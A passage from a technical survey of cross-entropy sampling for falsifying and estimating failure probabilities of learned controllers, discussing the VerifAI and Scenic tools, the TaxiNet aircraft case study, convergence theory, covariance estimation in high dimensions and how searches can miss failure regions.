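| Chain | 305 | direct only between neighbours |
| Separate distributions | 65 | none |

Two parameters are enough to show what separate distributions cannot represent. Suppose a car approaches a crossing either fast or slowly, a pedestrian steps out either early or late, and the controller fails only when both arrive together:

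| | Pedestrian early | Pedestrian late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast car | fails | passes |
| Slow car | passes | fails |

The first batch contains all four combinations equally often, and the tester refits to the half that fail. Half of those runs have a fast car and half have an early pedestrian, so the separate fits are 50% fast and 50% early, the same as at the start, and half of the next batch passes again. A distribution over the four combinations would give each failing combination a probability of 50%, and every run in the next batch would fail.

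In practice, random variation in a batch breaks the tie between the two kinds of failure. Suppose a small batch leaves the sampler with 60% fast cars and 60% early pedestrians, and the search uses no likelihood ratios. Of the failing runs in the next batch, 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, have a fast car and an early pedestrian. Over the next two batches, the share rises to 84% and then 96%, so the sampler produces many failures but nearly all of one kind.

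Choosing different parameters sometimes removes the problem. If the tester varies the time between the two arrivals instead of the moment when the pedestrian steps out, failures occur when that time is near zero at either speed, so separate distributions fit them well.

For continuous parameters, a normal distribution with correlations can represent parameters that vary together. It needs d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances for d parameters, or 210 for the 20 starting quantities in the highway test. Because it has only one peak, it can cover two distant failure regions only by also covering the safe region between them. This is one reason to use a mixture of normal distributions.

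### The experiments on hybrid systems

Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos tested their approach on hybrid systems, not on learned controllers. A hybrid system combines smooth change with sudden switches, like a car with an automatic gearbox, whose speed varies continuously while its gear jumps. Their sampler chose the inputs, and they scored each resulting trace by its robustness against a temporal logic requirement.

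Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos compared the cross-entropy method with other random and heuristic optimisers on a set of benchmark systems. The optimisers were all part of S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox. Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, in *S-TaLiRo*, describe it as searching for trajectories of minimal robustness in models built with Simulink, a program for building simulations from block diagrams. *Stochastic Local Search* lists simulated annealing and ant-colony optimisation among the toolbox's other methods. Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos found that cross-entropy sampling could discover violations faster and more consistently than the other optimisers, and called its performance "quite promising".

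Comparing the cross-entropy method with other guided methods is more informative than comparing it with uniform sampling. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, had already reported that a search guided by a robustness score falsifies requirements more consistently than uniform sampling. An advantage over uniform sampling could therefore come from the score rather than from how the cross-entropy method uses it.

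Rankings like this one also depend on each method's settings. *Results on the Falsification Benchmarks* later tested S-TaLiRo with cross-entropy, simulated annealing and uniform random sampling, all at their default settings, and predicted that tuning the optimisers for each problem would improve the results. The 2012 result is encouraging but not conclusive for learned controllers, because a neural network that processes camera images may respond to small changes in a scene much less regularly than a gearbox responds to the throttle.

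### Choosing a score

A pass-or-fail score gives no guidance before the first failure. With the cross-entropy method, every run in a batch without failures would get the same score and meet the cut-off, so the refit would return roughly the distribution the tester started with. *Evaluating Solvers and Semantics for Falsification*, by Lidén Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson, uses a pass-or-fail score as a baseline for judging graded scores.

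Even a graded score can lead the search to failures that the controller didn't cause, as the aircraft test shows. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline at all times. If d(s) is the aircraft's distance from the centreline at time s, the robustness of that requirement is the smallest value of 1.5 − d(s) over the run. But many runs started up to 8 m away. A run that starts at 8 m scores −6.5 or less even if the steering is perfect, so a search would end up starting the aircraft far from the line.

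For those runs, Fremont and colleagues therefore used a weaker requirement: within ten seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the line and then stay there. With t for the moment from which the aircraft must stay near the line, the rules for "eventually" and "always" give:

f = max over t ≤ 10 of [ min over s ≥ t of (1.5 − d(s)) ]

A later t leaves fewer moments to check, so t = 10 always gives the maximum. The score is therefore 1.5 m minus the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline after the first ten seconds. An aircraft that starts 8 m away passes with a score of 0.6 if its largest distance after those ten seconds is 0.9 m. Near one runway intersection, scores fell to about −30 because the aircraft got more than 30 m from the line.

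### How VerifAI and Scenic run the search

VerifAI connects these choices in a loop. A sampler picks values for the scenario parameters and sends them to the simulator, which runs the controller and returns a record of what happened. A program called the monitor computes the score, which the sampler can use to pick the next values. VerifAI stores failing runs in a table for later analysis. Because the simulator is a separate program that exchanges messages with VerifAI, testers can attach different simulators. The user guide's example allows 1,000 runs and counts any score below 0.5 as a violation.

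VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists random and Halton sampling as passive, and cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation as active. (Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next run.) "Active sampling" in the VerifAI case studies therefore need not mean the cross-entropy method.

Testers can describe the scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which an object's position or colour can be random. A Scenic program originally defined a fixed distribution, which ruled out adaptive search. Fremont and colleagues added parameters whose values come from an outside sampler. In Scenic's current source code, the default is Halton sampling, and the tester can switch to cross-entropy with a single line.

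The cross-entropy sampler keeps a separate piecewise-constant distribution, or histogram, for each parameter. The histogram divides the parameter's range into intervals and gives each interval a probability, and all values within an interval are equally likely. The tester can supply a starting distribution, or prior, for any parameter, and Scenic converts a bell curve into a histogram if necessary. When at least one parameter has a prior, Scenic divides the range of each continuous parameter that lacks one into five equal intervals, each with a probability of 20%.

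Five equal intervals can raise the sampling density by a factor of at most five for each parameter. If a controller fails only in one hundredth of a parameter's range, a sampler that always chooses the right interval still finds a failure in only one run in twenty. Because the distributions are separate, the sampler, like any other factorised fit, also cannot represent a dependence between the car's speed and the pedestrian's timing.

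The textbook update for a histogram is the same as the one for clear, rain and fog, but with intervals instead of kinds of weather. VerifAI's sampler appears to work somewhat differently. Scenic returns a score after each run rather than after a batch. It also rejects scenes that break the tester's constraints and gives them a default score of 1. According to a comment in the code, this value is positive so that the cross-entropy sampler will not update.

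If the sampler ignores all positive scores, as the comment suggests, it lacks the falling threshold described earlier. Zero separates passes from failures, so a near miss that scores 0.1 would have no more influence than an uneventful run, and the sampler would keep drawing from its starting distribution until it found a failure. That distribution would therefore matter a great deal when failures are rare. Fremont and colleagues propose that an engineer who suspects where a failure lies can write the suspicion into a Scenic program, which then gives the cross-entropy sampler its starting distribution.

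### Traffic cones and a balancing pole

Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to avoid traffic cones and a disabled vehicle. Ordinary image processing kept it in its lane, while a neural network estimated the distance to the cones. When the estimate fell below 15 m, the car changed lanes. The car was required to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot during the lane change. The search varied the position and orientation of all objects, the disabled vehicle's colour, and the tested car's speed and reaction time.

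In the search, the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, and the car then changed lanes too late and hit the disabled vehicle. Dreossi and colleagues credit "active samplers" guided by robustness, but do not say which ones, so this failure is not clear evidence for the cross-entropy method. They used random starting positions in a second driving test, which reconstructed a 2017 accident at an intersection in Tempe, Arizona.

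In the cart-pole test, a cart moves back and forth to balance an upright pole. The controller was fully learned. It was a neural network trained for 100,000 episodes by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The search varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 runs.

It is unclear how Dreossi and colleagues chose those runs. They describe the parameters as randomly sampled in the caption of their plot, but write in the text that the training reward guided the sampling, and they don't name a sampler in either place. If the sampling was uniformly random, about 3.8% of the parameter space fails, give or take 1.2 percentage points, and a random search would need only 26 runs on average to find its first failure. If the reward guided the search, the 38 failures do not measure the size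 of the failure region. The reward would also have given little guidance, because as they describe it, it turns negative when the cart moves more than 2.4 m or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (they changed these limits slightly for the test), which separates failures from passes but does not rank the passes.

### The taxiing aircraft

Of these VerifAI cases, only the aircraft study names the cross-entropy sampler, and it identifies which sampler was used for each step. Boeing supplied TaxiNet without saying which images it had used for training, so the Berkeley researchers did not know in advance where the gaps in the training data were.

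In more than 4,000 randomly sampled runs of 30 seconds each, TaxiNet met the weaker requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1% of runs. Fremont and colleagues then plotted the scores against each parameter. TaxiNet performed poorly in the dim light of early morning, and the aircraft veered off the runway when it started around 1,350 to 1,500 m along it, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

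The effect of clouds was harder to explain. TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky at 8 am, but did worse under a clear sky at 2 pm. As with the car and the pedestrian, separate distributions for cloud type and time of day could not represent this pattern. Fremont and colleagues suspected that the cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the camera's view in the afternoon and is much fainter under cloud. To test this, they used Halton sampling to spread runs evenly over the day under a clear sky, once with shadows and once without. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared when they switched the shadows off.

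They also reran the failures using the aircraft's true position instead of the neural network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering. Retraining the network on new images from a wide range of conditions raised the success rate to 82%, but the intersection remained a problem.

Fremont and colleagues then applied the cross-entropy sampler to the retrained system for around 1,200 runs to find the remaining failures. The sampler started from a uniform distribution over 2,000 m of runway, which gives each 200 m stretch a probability of 10%. By the end, the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 m had about 79%, the stretch before it had 16%, and the first 200 m had 5%. The retrained system performed worst in these three stretches.

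This shows that the sampler can find a weakness in a realistic simulator, but the task was not hard. The retrained system still failed in 18% of ordinary random runs, so 1,200 of those would have produced more than 200 failures. Fremont and colleagues also already knew about the intersection from their plots. The sampler's contribution was to produce a distribution concentrated on failures automatically, so nobody had to write one by hand.

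They hoped to use that distribution for further training. Enlarging the training data by 20% with images drawn from it left the success rate at 82%. Adding the same number of images from the original broad range of conditions raised the rate to 85%, and adding images from the intersection alone lowered it to 73%.

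## Does the search converge, and to what?

By the end of the aircraft test, the cross-entropy sampler had put most of its probability on one stretch of runway. Most people would say it had converged, but that word can mean four things:

- The sampling distribution stops changing from batch to batch.
- The temporary thresholds fall all the way to the real failure threshold γ.
- The search finds the lowest safety score in the whole parameter space.
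- The estimate p̂ is close to the failure probability p.

The sampling distribution can stop changing without having settled on a failure. In many applications of the optimisation form, de Boer and colleagues saw it shrink to a single point, but that point may be a harmless scenario.

### Do the thresholds reach the failure level?

In the worked example with one scenario parameter, an elite fraction of 0.1 brought the threshold down to γ in three batches. *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy* (Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein, 2002) gives an example in which the thresholds can stall forever. A run has five independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and fails if all five are at least 3. The safety score is 3 minus the shortest time, and p is e⁻¹⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. The sampler can change the average v of the waiting times, and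 the batches are so large that sampling error is negligible.

In the worst tenth of a batch, all five times exceed v × ln(10)/5, or 0.46v. An exponential waiting time has no memory, so times known to exceed some value c average c + 1 under the base distribution. The refit therefore sets v to 0.46v + 1. Starting from v = 1, the worst tenth has times above 0.46, then 0.67, then 0.77, and the cut-off creeps up towards 0.85 but never gets near 3. With an elite fraction of 0.02 the cut-off is 0.78v instead, and it passes 3 in the eighth batch. For n waiting times with base average u and a target of x, Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein show that the method reaches the right parameters only if

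ρ ≤ exp(−nx / (x + u))

which is 0.0235 here. The usual advice to pick ρ between 0.01 and 0.1 therefore includes values that fail on this problem, and a tester with a closed controller cannot work out the limit in advance.

They remedy this by adjusting ρ during the search. If the threshold no longer improves by at least a set amount, the algorithm lowers ρ, and if no value of ρ helps, it enlarges the batch. They prove that this version reaches γ after a finite number of batches with probability 1 if failures have a positive probability under every sampling distribution in the family. Under some further conditions, such as a closed and bounded set of permitted parameters, the fitted parameters also approach the best ones in the family as the batches grow.

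This is reassuring, but it gives little idea of how many runs the algorithm needs. A large enough batch from any such distribution will contain failures, but that batch could be 10¹⁹ runs. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein recognise the problem and suggest stopping when ρ gets too small or the batch too large.

The final estimate can also be inaccurate even when the search reaches γ. They tested the method on a production line with 50 random service times and repeated each estimate 100 times. The average estimate had a margin of error of 21% for a probability of around 5 in 100,000, and 97% for one of around 3 × 10⁻²⁷, although the search reached γ in both cases. Naive Monte Carlo produced no events in the second case. Homem-de-Mello's later paper, *A Study on the Cross-Entropy Method for Rare-Event Probability Estimation* (2007), establishes some convergence properties for a version that does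 not assume a particular family of distributions.

### Does it find the lowest score?

Costa, Jones and Kroese (2007) prove the main result for parameters with discrete values, such as clear, rain and fog, in *Convergence properties of the cross-entropy method for discrete optimization*. They show that a popular version of the method converges and finds an optimal solution with a probability that can be made arbitrarily close to 1. They also give conditions under which the search eventually generates an optimal solution with probability 1.

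Smoothing makes guarantees of this kind possible. Suppose a scenario has ten yes-or-no parameters, each starting at 50%, and just one of the 1,024 combinations has the lowest score. A smoothed update never cuts a probability to less than 1 − α times its old value. After t updates, the chance that a run draws that combination is therefore at least (1 − α)¹⁰ᵗ / 1,024, whatever the earlier scores were.

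With α = 0.7, a single update can cut the chance of drawing the best combination to 6 millionths of its previous value, so only the first batch adds much to the guaranteed chance of ever drawing it. With batches of 100, that chance is guaranteed to be at least about 9% for α = 0.7 and above 99.99% for α = 0.001.

The guarantee requires many runs. With α = 0.001, the search is guaranteed about a 61% chance of success after 1,000 runs. Random search would have a 62% chance by then, and trying every combination takes 1,024 runs. The calculation leaves out anything the search learns from its scores, so the real search may do far better, but that improvement depends on the scores being informative.

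A constant α always leaves some chance that the search never draws the best combination, but a decreasing α can remove that chance. Suppose α starts at 0.067 and falls to about 0.01 by the tenth update, on a schedule that makes the guaranteed chance of drawing the best combination in each run shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these chances then grows without limit, so the search will eventually draw the best combination. But the sum grows so slowly that a 95% guarantee takes about 12 trillion batches, which is too many for the guarantee to be a good reason to run the search.

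Hu and Hu (2009), in *On the performance of the cross-entropy method*, take another route. The smoothing rule can be rewritten as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α(θ′ − θₜ₋₁)

This is a step towards a noisy target, and the theory of such procedures, called stochastic approximation, is well developed. Hu and Hu use the connection to study whether the method converges and how fast. In the standard theory, the steps shrink slowly enough that the search can still travel any distance, but fast enough for the noise to average out. The parameters then typically approach a point where the average refit leaves them unchanged. That point need not correspond to the lowest score, and a tester cannot use a rate that holds as the number of batches goes to infinity to predict what 1,200 runs will find.

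The assumptions behind such theorems matter in practice. *On the convergence of the cross-entropy method* (Margolin, 2005) proves convergence only for some modified versions of the method. *Cross-Entropy method* (Dambreville, 2006) shows with simple examples that the search can fail when the assumptions of a convergence result no longer hold.

### How a search can stop short

In the earlier worked example, the tester fixed the variance of the bell curve at 1. Suppose the tester now refits the variance as well and uses the optimisation form, but changes nothing else, so failures still start at x = 4.

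The first refit moves the mean to 1.755, as before, but the elite runs have a standard deviation of only 0.411, because cutting off the tail of a bell curve leaves a narrow slice. Since the score is linear, the same thing happens in every batch on a smaller scale: the mean moves by 1.755 of the current standard deviations, and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.411 of its previous value. The total distance is

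1.755 × (1 + 0.411 + 0.411² + …) = 1.755 / (1 − 0.411) = 2.98

| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that a run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 in 31,600 |
| Second | 1.76 | 0.41 | 1 in 42 million |
| Third | 2.48 | 0.17 | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| In the limit | 2.98 | 0 | none |

The first batch had the best chance of finding a failure, so a tester would have done better to keep drawing from the starting distribution. The printout still looks like that of a successful search, because the scores improve in every batch and the distribution settles.

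Likelihood ratios prevent this particular stall because they make the fitted spread shrink much more slowly. With them, the cut-offs are 1.28, 2.28, 3.03 and 3.65, and the fifth batch reaches 4.

They cause a different problem, which affects the accuracy of p̂. The variance of p̂ depends on the average of w² under the sampling density q, which is the integral of p₀²/q over the failures. If q is a bell curve with variance σ², the exponent of p₀²/q is roughly x²(1/(2σ²) − 1) for large x. When σ² is below 1/2, the coefficient of x² is positive and the integral is infinite. A bell curve fitted to the failures beyond 4 has a variance of about 0.05, so the best fit in the family gives an estimate with infinite variance.

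With one parameter, this is less serious than it sounds. A thousand runs from that bell curve seldom include any beyond x = 4.9, where only about 1.5% of the failure probability lies, so the estimate is usually slightly too low. But the tester's error estimate will not show this, because the runs with enormous weights are missing from the sample. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* likewise attributes slow convergence and instability at very small failure probabilities to mixtures whose tails are too light.

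### Keeping the sampler wide enough

Smoothing is the usual defence against early collapse, but its effect depends heavily on what the tester smooths. In the optimisation example, smoothing the mean and the standard deviation equally does not prevent the collapse. With α = 0.5 each step is half as long, but the standard deviation also shrinks half as much. The two effects cancel exactly, so the search stops in the same place after more batches.

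| Change to the search | How far the mean can travel |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| α = 0.5 for mean and standard deviation | 2.98 |
| α = 0.5 for mean and variance | 3.73 |
| Elite fraction of 0.01 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 for standard deviation only | 5.96 |
| Starting standard deviation of 2 | 5.96 |

The failures start at 4, so only the last two changes are enough to reach them. The decreasing factor that Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein apply to the variance also works here. With their formula at β = 0.8 and q = 5, and no smoothing of the mean, the mean passes 4 at the fifth refit. But all these distances are finite, and a tester who doesn't know where the failures are can't tell whether 5.96 is far enough.

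A variance floor removes the limit. If the tester never lets the standard deviation fall below 0.1, the mean in this example keeps moving by at least 0.1755 per batch and passes 4 at the tenth refit. Adding a small constant to the variance after every refit has a similar effect. However, the distribution then never settles, so the search keeps running simulations around its best scenario instead of converging on it. The floor must also suit the scale of each parameter. A standard deviation of 0.1 is sensible for a reaction time in seconds but tiny for a starting position in metres.

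Some published implementations add a constant for a different reason. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (El Masri, Morio and Simatos, 2020) adds one millionth to the variance to avoid rounding problems. In the example above, a search relying on that constant would need about 500 more batches to get from 2.98 to 4.

### What goes wrong with many parameters

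The problems with waiting times and with using a single bell curve would exist even if the averages were perfect. Real batches are finite, which adds errors that grow quickly with the number of scenario parameters.

El Masri and colleagues used a simple test. A run has d parameters, each standard normal under the base distribution, and fails if their sum is at least 3√d. Dividing the sum by √d gives another standard normal variable, so the failure probability is 1.35 in 1,000 for every d, which isn't rare. There is only one failure region and the scores point directly toward it, so the search should be easy.

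The search fitted a normal distribution with correlations between parameters, using about 8,000 runs in all. With 15 parameters, the errors were already significant. With 30, the average estimate of the failure probability was about 6 in 100 million, more than 20,000 times too low. With 100 or more, the search did not reach the failure threshold within ten batches. The cross-entropy method did much worse than naive sampling, since 8,000 naive runs would contain about 11 failures and give a relative error of 30% whatever the number of parameters.

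The problem is estimating the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances that describes the sampler's spread. El Masri and colleagues found that the method worked well when they supplied the correct matrix and it estimated only the mean, but failed when they supplied the correct mean and it estimated the whole matrix.

This is unsurprising, because a bell curve with correlations over d parameters has d(d + 3)/2 adjustable numbers, or 495 for 30 parameters. El Masri and colleagues used batches of 1,000 with an elite fraction of 0.1, so they had only 100 elite runs from which to fit 495 numbers. For the 424 parameters of the highway test, the count would be 90,524.

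Unequal likelihood ratios shrink the useful sample further. If three elite runs carry nearly all the weight, the fitted bell curve has almost no spread outside the plane through those runs, so the next batch hardly varies in any other direction. That batch matches the base distribution even less well, which makes its likelihood ratios more unequal still. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, say the method remains largely limited to low and moderate dimensions because the weights degenerate in this way and fitting requires large samples.

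Smoothing does not make the estimate accurate. With α between 0.5 and 0.7, El Masri and colleagues could make the search reach the failure threshold within ten batches and about 8,000 runs, but the estimates were often below 10⁻¹⁰ when the right answer was about 10⁻³. A tester who assumed the search had succeeded because it ended would have judged an unreliable system almost perfectly safe.

### How many runs does the covariance need?

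Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, worked out how the number of runs needed grows with the number of parameters d. They prove that a sample size that is a large multiple of d, which is ordinarily enough to estimate a covariance matrix, is not enough when the estimate uses likelihood ratios.

The reason is that one heavily weighted run can distort the estimated covariance matrix. In d dimensions a typical run lies at a distance of about √d from the centre, so a run with likelihood ratio L in a sample of N adds a false variance of about Ld/N in its own direction, where the true variance is around 1. The estimate is therefore accurate if N/d is much larger than the biggest likelihood ratio in the sample, and badly wrong if N/d is much smaller. The "phase transition" in the paper's title is this abrupt change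 in accuracy.

How big the largest ratio gets depends on λ, the sampler's smallest variance in any direction, compared with 1 for the base distribution. A rough calculation gives the main result:

1. Among N runs, the most extreme value in the narrow direction satisfies x² ≈ 2λ ln N.
2. The likelihood ratio in that direction grows like exp[(x²/2)(1/λ − 1)].
3. Putting the first line into the second gives a largest ratio of about N^(1−λ).
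4. N/d exceeds N^(1−λ) when N^λ exceeds d, that is, when N exceeds d^(1/λ).

For 100 parameters, d^(1/λ) is about 300 at λ = 0.8, 10,000 at λ = 0.5 and 100 million at λ = 0.25. These figures show how the number of runs grows, not the exact number needed, because the theorem leaves out constant factors. The ideal sampler is narrow in the direction of the failures, but the closer the search gets to that shape, the more runs it needs to estimate the next sampler.

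Beh and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a number of runs N much larger than d^(1/λ) is always enough. That many runs are also necessary when the sampler is narrow only in directions unrelated to failure, and sometimes even when it is narrow in exactly the right direction. In other cases fewer runs are enough, but N must always grow faster than d.

The theorem has three assumptions. Whether a run fails must depend on a limited number of combinations of the parameters, however many parameters there are. The sampler must be a Gaussian whose spread differs from that of the base distribution in only a few directions. And the failure probability must not shrink towards zero as d grows. The last assumption is a limitation for a theory of rare events, and Beh and colleagues say that the case where it does not hold is essentially unknown. The result is more useful for explaining the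 collapse than for choosing the batch size.

### Fitting the spread in fewer directions

If estimating the whole covariance matrix is the problem, one answer is to estimate less of it. El Masri and colleagues keep the base variance of 1 in every direction but one. At each refit they:

1. compute the weighted mean of the elite runs, as usual;
2. take the direction from the origin to that mean;
3. compute the weighted variance of the elite runs along that direction only;
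4. use this variance in that direction and 1 in all directions at right angles to it.

This leaves d + 1 numbers to fit and requires no extra simulations. The mean is a natural choice of direction because the search is already moving that way, towards the failures, and the cut-off tail of a bell curve is narrow in that direction. They compared it with separate bell curves, which have 2d numbers to fit, in the test where the sum of the parameters decides:

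| Method, with about 8,000 runs | Error with 30 parameters | With 100 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance matrix | 100% | threshold not reached | threshold not reached |
| Separate variances | 5.8% | 7.4% | 27.6% |
| Variance along the mean only | 4.6% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Naive Monte Carlo (calculated) | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With 300 parameters, using separate variances is hardly better than naive Monte Carlo, while the one-direction method still cuts the error by more than half. It therefore needs about a sixth as many runs as naive Monte Carlo to reach the same error. The gain should be larger for rarer failures.

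Beh and colleagues tested the same idea on failure probabilities between 3 in 10 million and 7 in a million, with 100 parameters in one problem and 334 in two others. They used 5,000 or 10,000 runs per refit and 2,000 for the final estimate. Without projection, the search either did not converge or had errors close to 100%. Restricting the refit to the direction with the smallest estimated variance also gave very poor results. Restricting it to the direction of the mean gave satisfactory results on two of the three problems, but a curved failure boundary in 334 dimensions remained difficult.

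The smallest-variance direction probably failed because the smallest of several hundred noisy variances is likely to be small by accident. Its failure also fits the theory, because the more successful versions kept their smallest variance larger. Beh and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the tests with the improved cross-entropy method, which replaces the hard elite cut-off with gradual weights. These results support the theorem reasonably well, even though the rare-event problems only loosely fit its assumptions. However, all three test problems are formulas rather than simulators.

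Uribe and colleagues replace the pass-or-fail boundary with a smooth approximation, compute the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the parameters at the sampled runs, and choose the few directions in which these gradients are largest. The search then fits its distribution in those directions alone and keeps the base distribution in the rest. They call the selected space the failure-informed subspace, and their approach provides a way to control the error from ignoring the other directions.

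Gradients are hard to obtain when testing controllers, because a closed controller in a commercial simulator usually provides no derivatives. Approximating them by changing one parameter at a time would take 424 extra runs for every gradient in the highway test. A collision or a sudden lane change can also make the score jump, and at a jump there is no gradient to approximate. El Masri and colleagues' method uses no derivatives, so it is easier to attach to a driving simulator.

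Both methods need failure to depend mainly on a few combinations of parameters. That is plausible if a controller fails whenever surrounding drivers are aggressive, and less so if each failure requires its own precise arrangement of cars. The direction of the mean is also uninformative when failures lie on opposite sides of the parameter space. If a controller fails at both x ≥ 10 and x ≤ −10, the mean of the failures under a standard normal distribution is x = 0, where the controller is safe.

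## How can the search miss failures, and what does finding none show?

A cross-entropy search can reach the failure threshold, settle on a stable sampling distribution and find hundreds of failures, yet still miss most of the failure probability. A small change to the earlier one-parameter example is enough to cause this.

### A search that looks successful

As before, the scenario parameter x is standard normal in real use, the controller fails when x is at least 4, and the safety score is 4 − x. Suppose the controller also fails when x is at most −3.5, but the score doesn't fall as x approaches −3.5. A run at x = −3.49 scores 7.49, so it looks like one of the safest in the batch, but at x = −3.5 the score drops below zero. This lower region has a probability of 23.3 in 100,000, about seven times the upper region's 3.2, so the true failure probability is 26.4 in 100,000.

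The tester uses batches of 1,000 runs, an elite fraction of 0.1 and a fixed variance of 1. The chance that the first batch contains a run from the lower region is 1 − (1 − 0.000233)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 21%. The other 79% of the time, the search behaves as if the lower region did not exist:

| Batch | Mean of sampling distribution | Chance that a run lands in the upper region | Chance that it lands in the lower region |
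|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Second | 1.76 | 1.2% | 1 in 14 million |
| Third | 3.32 | 25% | 1 in 220 billion |
| Final | 4.23 | 59% | 1 in 190 trillion |

The final 1,000 runs contain about 590 failures, all from the upper region. They give an estimated failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000 with a relative error of 6.7%, so the tester would report a 95% range of roughly 2.8 to 3.6 in 100,000. The true probability is eight times the estimate. The whole search took 4,000 runs, and the same number of naive runs would have had a 61% chance of finding the lower region.

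### A score that gives no warning

Most of this error comes from the score. Suppose the score fell at the same rate toward both failure regions, so that f(x) is the smaller of 4 − x and x + 3.5. About three quarters of the elite runs in the first batch would come from the lower side, and the mean would move to −0.80 instead of 1.76. The search would usually continue downward and end near −3.75. It would miss the upper region, but its estimate of 23.3 in 100,000 would be only 12% too low.

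A score can also mislead when it falls smoothly everywhere. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) constructed a problem with two normally distributed parameters and two circular failure regions. The larger circle has radius 1 and comes within 4 units of the origin. The smaller has radius 0.5 and comes no closer than 4.5 units, so it is less probable. The score is the distance to the larger circle or a hundredth of the distance to the smaller one, whichever is less.

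Dividing the distance to the small circle by 100 makes almost every run look close to that circle. The distance to the large circle is the smaller of the two only within about 0.06 units of the large circle's edge, so the search heads for the small circle, which is the less probable region. Both the cross-entropy method and a related method, multilevel splitting, greatly underestimated the failure probability. A driving score that mixes units could have the same effect.

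### Several regions and a sampler with one peak

The 12% error that remains with a better score comes from the sampler, since a bell curve with a variance of 1 cannot cover regions at both −3.5 and 4. The likelihood ratios show what goes wrong. For any number of standard normal parameters, a sampler whose bell curve is centred on a failure a gives run x the weight

w(x) = exp(−|a|²/2) × exp(−a·(x − a))

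A flat boundary through a, at right angles to the line from the origin to a, divides the space in two. Beyond the boundary, a·(x − a) is positive, so no failure there has a weight above exp(−|a|²/2). On the origin's side, the weights grow exponentially with distance from the boundary, so failures there need their own peak. The tester would place it at the most likely of these failures, and keep adding peaks until every failure lies beyond at least one peak's boundary.

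The resulting peaks are called dominating points. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that a mixture with a peak at every dominating point estimates the failure probability efficiently, under some conditions on the failure region. If the mixture leaves one out, the guarantee no longer holds. A single connected region can also have several dominating points if its boundary curves around the origin.

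The 2020 paper tested this on a two-parameter problem with two dominating points and extremely small failure probabilities, such as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. With a single bell curve, the cross-entropy method found only one of the points. Its probability estimates were consistently about 50% too low, although its estimated relative error was below 5% in all but the rarest setting. The method performed well with a mixture of two bell curves.

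A second peak would not have solved the problem in the original example, though. Unless the first batch happens to contain a run from the lower region, no elite run will come from there, so a mixture would fit both peaks to the upper side.

### Bad luck in an early batch

The first batch matters so much because every refit lowers the sampling density where there were no elite runs. In the example, the first refit alone cuts the chance of sampling the lower region by a factor of about 3,000.

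If the score does show when a scenario is close to the failure region, the search only needs to draw one such scenario. If these scenarios make up 1% of the base distribution, a batch of 1,000 misses all of them in about one search in 23,000, but a batch of 100 misses them all in 37% of searches. Testers with slow simulators may be tempted to use batches that small.

A single run in the lower region may not be enough to correct the estimate either. In the 21% of cases where the example's first batch reaches that region, usually only one of the 100 elite runs comes from it. The mean then moves to about 1.70 instead of 1.76, and the second batch has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing another such run. The estimate will be just as wrong as before. But the search has already succeeded at falsification, as long as the tester records every failing run and not just the final distribution.

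### What the search never varies

No search method, including random search and grid search, can find failures caused by a condition that is missing from the scenario parameters. Suppose a tester simulates only clear weather, but 5% of real trips are foggy and the controller fails in 1% of those. Fog then adds 50 in 100,000 to the failure probability, more than both regions of the example combined.

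A simulation can leave out behaviour as well as weather. Arief and colleagues simulated a car following a human driver for 60 seconds and described the human by 15 random actions, one every four seconds, which is too coarse to represent a short tap on the brake. According to the 2021 paper, test cases taken from crash records may lack situations that arise because one of the cars is automated, since those records contain only human drivers.

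### Right on average, almost always too low

The estimate in the example is eight times too low, but the average over many repetitions of the final batch would be correct, because the final bell curve gives some density to every x. In all but about 1 in 190 billion repetitions, none of the 1,000 runs comes from the lower region, and the estimate is about 3.2 in 100,000. In the rare exception, one run comes from that region, with a likelihood ratio of about 43 billion. Dividing by 1,000 runs gives an estimate of about 43 million, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Averaged over 190 billion repetitions, that result adds the missing 23 in 100,000.

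The estimator's true relative error, which includes those rare repetitions, is about 800,000, or 80 million per cent. The tester calculates 6.7 per cent because the sample again contains none of the enormous weights.

Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this in the 2021 paper. The base distribution is standard normal, failures lie at x ≥ γ and x ≤ −kγ for some k between 0 and 3, and the sampler is a normal distribution with mean γ and variance 1. Here γ is a position on the x axis, and setting γ = 4 and k = 0.875 gives almost exactly the example. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially. But unless the number of runs does too, the estimate will very probably be close to the probability of x ≥ γ alone, and the relative variance calculated from the runs will grow only in proportion to γ.

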